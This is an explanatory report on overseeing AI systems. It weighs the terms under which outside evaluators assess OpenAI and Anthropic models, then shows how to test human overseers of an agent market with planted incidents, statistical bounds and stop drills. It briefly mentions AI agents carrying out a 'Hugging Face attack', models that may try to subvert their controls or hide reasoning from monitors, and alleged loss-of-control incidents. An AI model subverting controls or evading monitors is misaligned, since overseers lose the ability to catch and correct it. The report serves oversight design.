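| Payment by the company | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear | Unclear | Evaluators must not take funding from Anthropic |

These stays are longer than those of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first gave the three investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, or at most 18 working days between them. Apollo's team of six will have about 500 working days over four months. Transluce's six weeks will include the Christmas holidays.

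The METR assessment at OpenAI is smaller than METR wanted. In October, METR proposed that outside researchers doing such work should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its version would be "less expansive". The scope of METR's second task, checking whether OpenAI's monitors recognise dangerous behaviour, was still under discussion when the company announced it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

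### The terms against the five conditions

Transluce has the clearest terms on independence of OpenAI's four assessors. It takes no money for the pilot and has editorial control of its report. But it needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Security screening is reasonable, but a company could also use it to turn away its toughest critic without giving the real reason.

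Goodfire is the doubtful case because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Even so, it is closer to a specialist helping OpenAI's engineers than to an inspector, and its work may be valuable in that role.

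Both companies chose their own evaluators, so they fail a test of independent selection, which the letter doesn't include. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported far more truthfully under a package of reforms that included taking the choice of auditor away from the plants.

The second condition, several organisations with different expertise, is the easiest to meet if only the number matters. OpenAI has four and Anthropic has at least three. But the forum also wants them to cover a range of risks, and OpenAI's first assessments all concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Anthropic's group covers a wider range because SecureBio works on the risks of biological and chemical weapons, although only METR has deep access.

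Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI ask for redactions of "other non-public information", which could include almost anything the evaluators learn inside the company. The forum's list of grounds for redaction is much shorter. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. In return, the board's safety committee will receive the complete findings, which is better than the Illinois rule that lets a developer redact the state's copy of an audit.

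Apollo has a different restriction. If an engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over information that employees are best placed to provide.

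Apollo calls its right to describe such limits "meta-transparency". Transluce has a similar arrangement and will list the access it requested and which requests OpenAI approved or declined. An oversight service for an agent market could easily copy this. A firm that refused a request for records might still keep their contents private, but it would know that the refusal would become public.

The fourth condition, protection from retaliation, is the weakest part. None of the terms described here rules out lawsuits or guarantees an evaluator's income after a hostile report. Transluce has no fee to lose, but it can lose access. It and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while hoping to be invited back. METR faces the same pressure at Anthropic unless its access has a fixed term that the company can't cut short.

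OpenAI's terms clearly do not meet the fifth condition. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo can examine only the claims, models and periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property.

Anthropic comes much closer. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that the company encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. But METR can't see legally privileged material or details of model architecture, whereas the forum's letter allows exceptions only for other people's sensitive data. A founder might accept both exclusions. Legal advice rarely shows how an AI system behaves, though it could show what the company knew about a danger and when.

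### Critics of OpenAI's terms, and its reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. When an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably make an employee with a serious worry hesitate to contact Apollo. Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems.

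In the months before the Hugging Face attack, people at OpenAI noticed odd behaviour more than once and decided not to stop the tests. An evaluator would need the staff's messages or honest interviews to find out why, because a record of the agents' actions shows only what the agents did.

Narrow scopes can also keep evaluators from seeing incidents. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that allegation yet, but an evaluator limited to agreed models and periods could do excellent work and still miss most of the incidents on such a list.

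Some of the sharpest criticism comes from former staff. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the attack, and one of three safety employees the company dismissed before the announcement. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak may have a grievance, but he knows better than most people what outside investigators need. Mother Jones is also critical, and discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

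OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. It said it expects to deepen these relationships and will share what it learns. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

This reply is partly fair. A company that has just had several security failures has good reason to be careful about whom it lets in, and a pilot is a sensible way to find out which rules work. Outsiders had also seen much less before. The claim about standards is harder to accept, because AEF-1 already existed and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of this pilot. OpenAI could say that the industry hasn't agreed on AEF-1, which is voluntary and has few users. But it can't easily argue that broader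 access is impractical, because Anthropic had given METR such access a month earlier.

The evaluators also made concessions. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the forum's letter in a personal capacity, and eight weeks later Transluce accepted terms that fall short of it. Transluce published those terms in detail and calls the pilot a first step. Accepting them may well be better than staying outside, but it shows how little bargaining power evaluators have when no law requires companies to admit any.

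### Shared funders and former colleagues

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) raises an objection that none of these contracts addresses. Many of the forum's twelve member organisations grew with money from charities in the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in catastrophic risk from AI. Some of the billionaires behind those charities also invest in AI companies. Staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators, and sometimes between evaluators. One METR board member, for example, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

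The forum's first condition covers ownership, governance, business ties and payment for results, but not an evaluator whose main donor also owns shares in the company. Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. He suggests imagining the same network with oil companies in place of AI companies, and expects most people would not call those evaluators independent.

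Two rules partly address this concern. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it, and Anthropic's evaluators must not hold its shares. Bak-Coleman expects supporters to add that donors have moved their stakes into charitable funds and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that he is concerned about the structure and whether the public can trust it, rather than any individual's honesty.

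His map shows who knows and funds whom, but not that any donor changed a finding, and the Gujarat evidence concerns a more direct conflict of interest. Former employees of AI companies also have knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. Still, evaluators who share former employers and donors may also share assumptions about which dangers matter, even though they were brought in for their independent judgement. Paying evaluators from a pooled levy would weaken the tie to donors. Adding a team from outside this network, such as fraud investigators or bank examiners, would help counter the shared assumptions.

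### When access becomes evidence

Giving an evaluator a desk, a laptop and a password doesn't show that a model is safe or that the evaluator would notice if it weren't. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the think tank Brookings, makes this distinction in its title and discusses how to make the results of these arrangements useful.

One way to do so is to have the evaluator test a definite claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them in public reports. The OpenAI pilot follows this plan with four claims:

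- Training did not give models a reason to subvert their controls.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

One clear counterexample could disprove the third claim, but failing to find one could not fully prove it. If the team found none, it would therefore need to report how many records it examined and how it chose them.

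Six people can't read very much. If Apollo's whole team read full-time for four months, it could finish roughly 80 transcripts of a million tokens each, a small fraction of what the Hugging Face investigators faced. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, makes a similar point about METR's team in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its arrangement with the inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but Krell notes that those banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice. He expects six people to find real problems in the areas they reach and to leave the rest unexamined. Evaluators will have to rely on AI analysts for much of the reading, and those analysts will make the kinds of errors that the Hugging Face investigators reported.

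More time inside a company doesn't guarantee better evidence either. In six days on site, the Hugging Face investigators produced a detailed public account of what hundreds of agents had done, because they had a specific event to explain and the records they needed. The public could learn less from a six-week assessment that followed an agreed list of tests and left internal models out of its report.

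Apollo also cautions that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when they make decisions. Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses its safety tests to decide whether a model is ready for release. This study may be the most useful assessment for someone designing an oversight service, because evaluators without a stop power can prevent harm only if their reports change what the company does.

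## Testing whether licensed overseers catch problems on the job

An oversight service staffed as in the earlier example could report that its overseers reviewed 730,000 cases last year, approved 98% of them and completed all their training, even if they caught nothing harmful.

Something similar happened in US airport security. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Aviation Security* (2020) that screeners at 435 commercial airports met the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) target of 90% for completing required training in 2016 and 2017. Yet a separate GAO report noted that covert tests in 2017 found deficiencies in the screeners' performance.

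Counts of reviews have the same weakness. Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some said they prompted an agent and approved its actions while paying attention only to whether the result seemed to work, yet a log would have recorded them as active reviewers.

### Five measures worth reporting

A planted incident is a staged fault that testers put into an overseer's normal workload. Because testers know which faults they planted, they can calculate how often overseers find them.

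| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Planted incidents caught ÷ all planted incidents | Easy incidents raise it |
| False alarm rate | Harmless test cases judged harmful ÷ all harmless test cases | Overseers may recognise the test cases |
| Time to detection | From the first harmful action to the overseer's finding | An average leaves out incidents that nobody found |
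| Time to effective stop | From the overseer's decision to the last harmful action in the chain | A cancellation receipt may arrive long before the work stops |
| Reversal rate | Interventions later reversed ÷ all interventions | A low rate may mean that firms can't appeal |

If overseers find seven of ten incidents in an average of 12 minutes, reporting only that average makes them look better than they are, because it leaves out the three they missed. "Seven of ten within 30 minutes" is a more accurate summary, if all seven met that limit.

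A small chance of serious harm can justify a hold, so testers should count a false alarm only when the overseer judges a harmless case to be harmful or uses a stronger power than the evidence supports.

### How airports plant threats

The idea of testing monitors by planting false targets predates airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, cites a 1964 discussion of it by the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who was writing about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports use a version called threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb to 1% to 4% of the bags on a screener's display. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the software planted it. If it did, the screener checks the bag again without the false image; otherwise, staff search the bag.

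The best evidence on what these tests measure comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, in which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They calculated the scores' reliability, meaning the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects skill instead of luck. A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups, but decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, require at least 0.8. On average, a screener had to see 125 planted images for the score's reliability to reach 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9.

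The required number grew during the study. Screeners' average scores rose until many were close to the maximum, which made good screeners hard to tell apart. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

They also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. Screeners whose scores on planted images were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught planted images more often than real items, so a score of 90% does not mean that someone catches 90% of real threats.

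Some planted images also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 planted images in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the other objects, which made it easier to spot. Without these images, the airport's overall miss rate would have been only slightly higher, at about 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

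### Whether planting improves detection

People are more likely to miss a threat when threats are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage task in which misses became four times as common when the share of bags with a threat fell from 50% to 1%. Planted threats might counteract this by making threats seem more common.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this with students who searched for letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, 32 students found 68.0% of the real targets when no extra targets were planted and 75.6% when some were. In another, some students saw only one kind of planted target, and they got no better at finding the other kind. An overseer who often meets planted double sales may therefore become more alert to double sales but no better at noticing price-fixing.

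The evidence from professionals is mixed. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found that trained screeners also miss rare targets (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, 2013). The screeners detected more threats during a test in which threats were frequent, and the improvement lasted when threats became rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Becker and colleagues also cite research in which airports with planted images detected more threats than airports without them, but they give no figures.

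By contrast, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, planted test cases did no better than having a second person check each scan. *What improves people's ability to detect rare targets*, a guide from the British security research centre CREST, suggests that planted images may not yet look real enough to change what screeners expect. A founder should therefore use planted incidents to measure detection, without counting on them to improve it.

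### Running planted incidents in an agent market

The organisation that rechecks overseers' decisions should design the test incidents, because the oversight service would be tempted to make them easy. The design team needs to include someone who knows the trade and someone who understands the agents. They can adapt closed cases, incidents from other markets and abuses that nobody has yet seen in this one.

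Testers should plant some incidents directly in the overseers' queue, which tests only the overseers, and others in the market's trade, which also tests the automated monitor. If the monitor escalates 90% of the incidents planted in the trade and overseers catch 90% of the ones it escalates, the whole system catches only 81%.

To keep the incidents realistic, designers should hide them in cases with an ordinary amount of clutter. At the airport, the threats projected by the software were obviously out of place much more often among loose items in a tray than in packed bags. Designers can also give experienced overseers a mixture of real and planted cases and ask them to pick out the planted ones. If the overseers do much better than chance, the incidents need more work.

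To keep live tests safe, the designers must use their own test agents, invented secrets and money that returns automatically. A small control team should know about every live test and end it if a real firm might lose money. Exercises that threaten the whole market should be run in a simulator. Planted cases must also not affect firms' reputations or enter the monitor's training data.

An overseer should learn whether a case was planted only after closing it, which is more careful than the feedback airport screeners get. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted image.

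Leaks can ruin a test without anyone noticing. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2009) investigated whether a TSA email titled "Notice of Possible Security Test" had compromised another government body's covert tests. In an agent market, the supervised firms and shift leaders should not know the test dates, and the designers should change the test accounts often. If several people must know about a test, each can be given a slightly different false detail, so that a leaked version shows who leaked it. The designers should also give an auditor a sealed description of each test incident before it starts, so that nobody can drop a failed test from the results or claim that a real incident the overseers missed was a test.

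### What 30 tests can show

Suppose overseers catch 30 of 30 planted incidents. If their true catch rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is p³⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.905:

lowest plausible catch rate = 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 90.5%

The perfect score therefore supports, with 95% confidence, only a true catch rate above about 90%. For 27 of 30, the bound is the value of p at which overseers would catch 27 or more only 5% of the time:

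P(27) + P(28) + P(29) + P(30) = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 76%

| Result | Observed catch rate | True rate is above, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 90% |
| 29 of 30 | 97% | 85% |
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 76% |
| 162 of 180 | 90% | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 100% | 95% |

Distinguishing a 95% catch rate from a 90% one takes about 180 tests. If the pass mark is at most 11 misses, an overseer with a true catch rate of 95% will pass about 81% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% about 5% of the time. Comparing two overseers, one at each rate, takes about 435 tests each for similar statistical power.

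Planting two incidents a day would give the service as a whole 180 results in three months. But each of its 67 overseers would see only about 11 a year, far too few to judge any one of them. If 2% of cases were planted, an overseer with 50 cases a shift would see one each shift, or about 220 a year. That is close to the average number the airport needed for a reliability of 0.8, although the number may be different for overseers if their performance varies more or less than screeners' does.

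Planting incidents at a 2% rate means 40 a day, too many to build by hand. Airports manage this with software that combines about 1,000 stored threats with bags that are always different. A service could similarly generate simple variants by changing the goods, prices and owners, and reserve two carefully built incidents a day for its overall score. But many copies of the same trick would not count as independent tests.

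### How planting can flatter the result

In the earlier alarm example, 1.8% of escalated cases are harmful, or about 36 of the 2,000 that overseers see each day. Adding 40 harmful test cases would roughly double the harmful share, to 3.7%. In a safer market with two harmful cases a day, the same 40 would increase the share twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2.1%. Overseers may then search harder than they would without the tests.

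Planting test cases may also help overseers catch real cases of the same kind, so its effect on the score isn't a problem for harms that the service continues to plant. The score is misleading when applied to harms that nobody plants, or to a market that has stopped planting. The designers can measure the effect by varying the planting rate at random from week to week. If overseers catch 94% when 4% of cases are planted and 85% when 0.5% are, then 85% is the better guide to detection without tests. The designers could also check this with occasional covert tests after several weeks with no planting.

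### A full stop drill

The service has to test whether it can stop incidents as well as catch them. In this example, the designers run a dummy version of the olive-oil job through four agents with different owners. The last agent copies invented figures from the designers' server every minute. The times are a starting point for a market to adjust.

| Minute | What happens | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
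| 0 | Copying begins and the monitor raises an alarm | An overseer receives it within 5 seconds |
| 5 | The overseer orders a stop and records why | The decision takes no more than 5 minutes |
| 6 | The market blocks new commitments and the payment service freezes the test payment | Both act within 1 minute of the order |
| 10 | The firm's duty contact answers and lists the work its agent has passed on | The list matches the designers' list |
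| 20 | Every link has stopped, or the market has cut it off | The server receives no further requests |
| 30 | The firm hands over its records and shows that unrelated work continues | The records are complete and no honest deal has failed |
| 60 | Someone who did not order the stop approves the restart | Old keys no longer work and no out-of-date task resumes |

The server's record matters most. If the overseer orders the stop at minute 5, all the receipts arrive by minute 7, and the server records the last request at minute 19, the stop took 14 minutes to take effect. A link whose state is unknown counts as a failure.

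The firm agrees to drills when it joins the market. It must have a contact on duty, register safe stopping points and keep a list of delegated work. It knows a drill will take place during the quarter but not when. Some drills should fall at night or on a weekend. In every second drill, the designers should tell the contact not to help, so they can check whether the stop works without the firm's cooperation. A firm that fails its own part should face a lower limit on its agents' trade until it passes a repeat drill.

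Drills are better at finding broken controls than at proving reliability. Four successes in four quarterly drills are only enough evidence to conclude that the true success rate is above about 47%. Small automatic tests, in which the market stops one dummy agent each day, can provide a larger sample.

### What should follow from a poor result

The service first has to find out why the incident went undetected. Nextgov's *TSA needs to improve undercover aviation security tests, GAO says* (2008) reports that when faulty equipment caused a failure in the TSA's covert tests of checked bags, inspectors declared the test invalid and did not record the reason. A service that did this would lose its best evidence of faults in its own tools.

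| Pattern in the misses | Response |
|---|---|
| One overseer scores poorly over a large number of tests | Retraining, then a new test |
| Most overseers miss the same kind of incident | A new training module, or a display that shows the missing record |
| Misses rise late in a shift or when the queue is long | Shorter blocks and fewer cases per person |
| The monitor never escalated the incident | A better monitor, and more random samples until it is ready |
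| Misses continue after these changes | Fewer agents allowed to operate |

Evidence from airport security supports giving overseers lighter workloads. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted images after ten minutes. It adds that breaks generally restore attention. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of image inspection at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* cautions that researchers know little about how performance changes over a session.

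Cutting the number of agents is the hardest response to impose on a market operator. Suppose overseers catch 92% of planted incidents at 25 cases a shift but only 75% at 50, and the service can't hire more people. Returning to 25 cases means halving escalations, which requires cutting the number of agents from 10,000 to 5,000 if the escalation rate stays the same. The market's rules should set this limit and its deadline before anyone knows the test results. GAO found that the TSA's new process for fixing weaknesses exposed by covert tests had not fully worked, and recommended that the agency set time limits.

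### Signs of oversight in name only

An overseer who approves nearly every case the monitor sends is a weak warning sign by itself, because most alarms are false. It becomes serious if the approved cases include planted incidents, or if the approval rate stays the same after the monitor starts sending different cases.

Review times are easier to interpret. A 3,000-word case file takes 12 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so if reviews typically take 90 seconds, overseers are skimming or relying on a summary. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays constant, or that take no longer when the agent's work is more complex. Overseers who stop asking questions have probably stopped reviewing, so Mitchell and colleagues would also track whether overseers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise.

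If overseers never intervene against a large firm, they may not be independent of it. If one firm accounts for 40% of trade and its agents misbehave as often as anyone else's, the chance that none of ten separate suspensions involves it is about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). But the firm may run better agents. To find out, the designers can plant matching incidents that appear to come from large and small firms and compare how overseers respond, provided the large firms have agreed beforehand to the use of their names.

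### Whether the statistics will be gamed

A sceptic can object that all of these measures will fail once careers depend on them. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Overseers could learn to recognise planted incidents by their style, or flag every case to get a perfect catch rate. Managers could choose easy tests. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores on planted images, which gives screeners a reason to learn what those images look like instead of searching the bags. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use for other purposes.

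Statistics can also become unreliable without cheating. GAO found that from 2009 to 2014, some US airports did not report their planted-image results to the TSA's national database, partly because of incompatible software. The TSA also judged the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes to be unreliable.

Some safeguards make the tests harder to game. Harmless test cases expose an overseer who flags everything, and the sealed descriptions make missing results detectable. The service can use individual scores to offer help, and reserve penalties for dishonesty or for poor results that persist after retraining. It should publish its overall results, including invalid tests, but keep the incidents themselves secret.

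Reports from outsiders are harder to game. Suppose victims and other outsiders report 20 harmful deals in a quarter, and overseers had already caught 10 of them. If those reports are a fair sample, overseers catch about half of all harmful deals, whatever their score on planted incidents. The sample will be somewhat biased, because a producer may notice a stolen secret, while buyers who each overpay by €6 for a table never find out.
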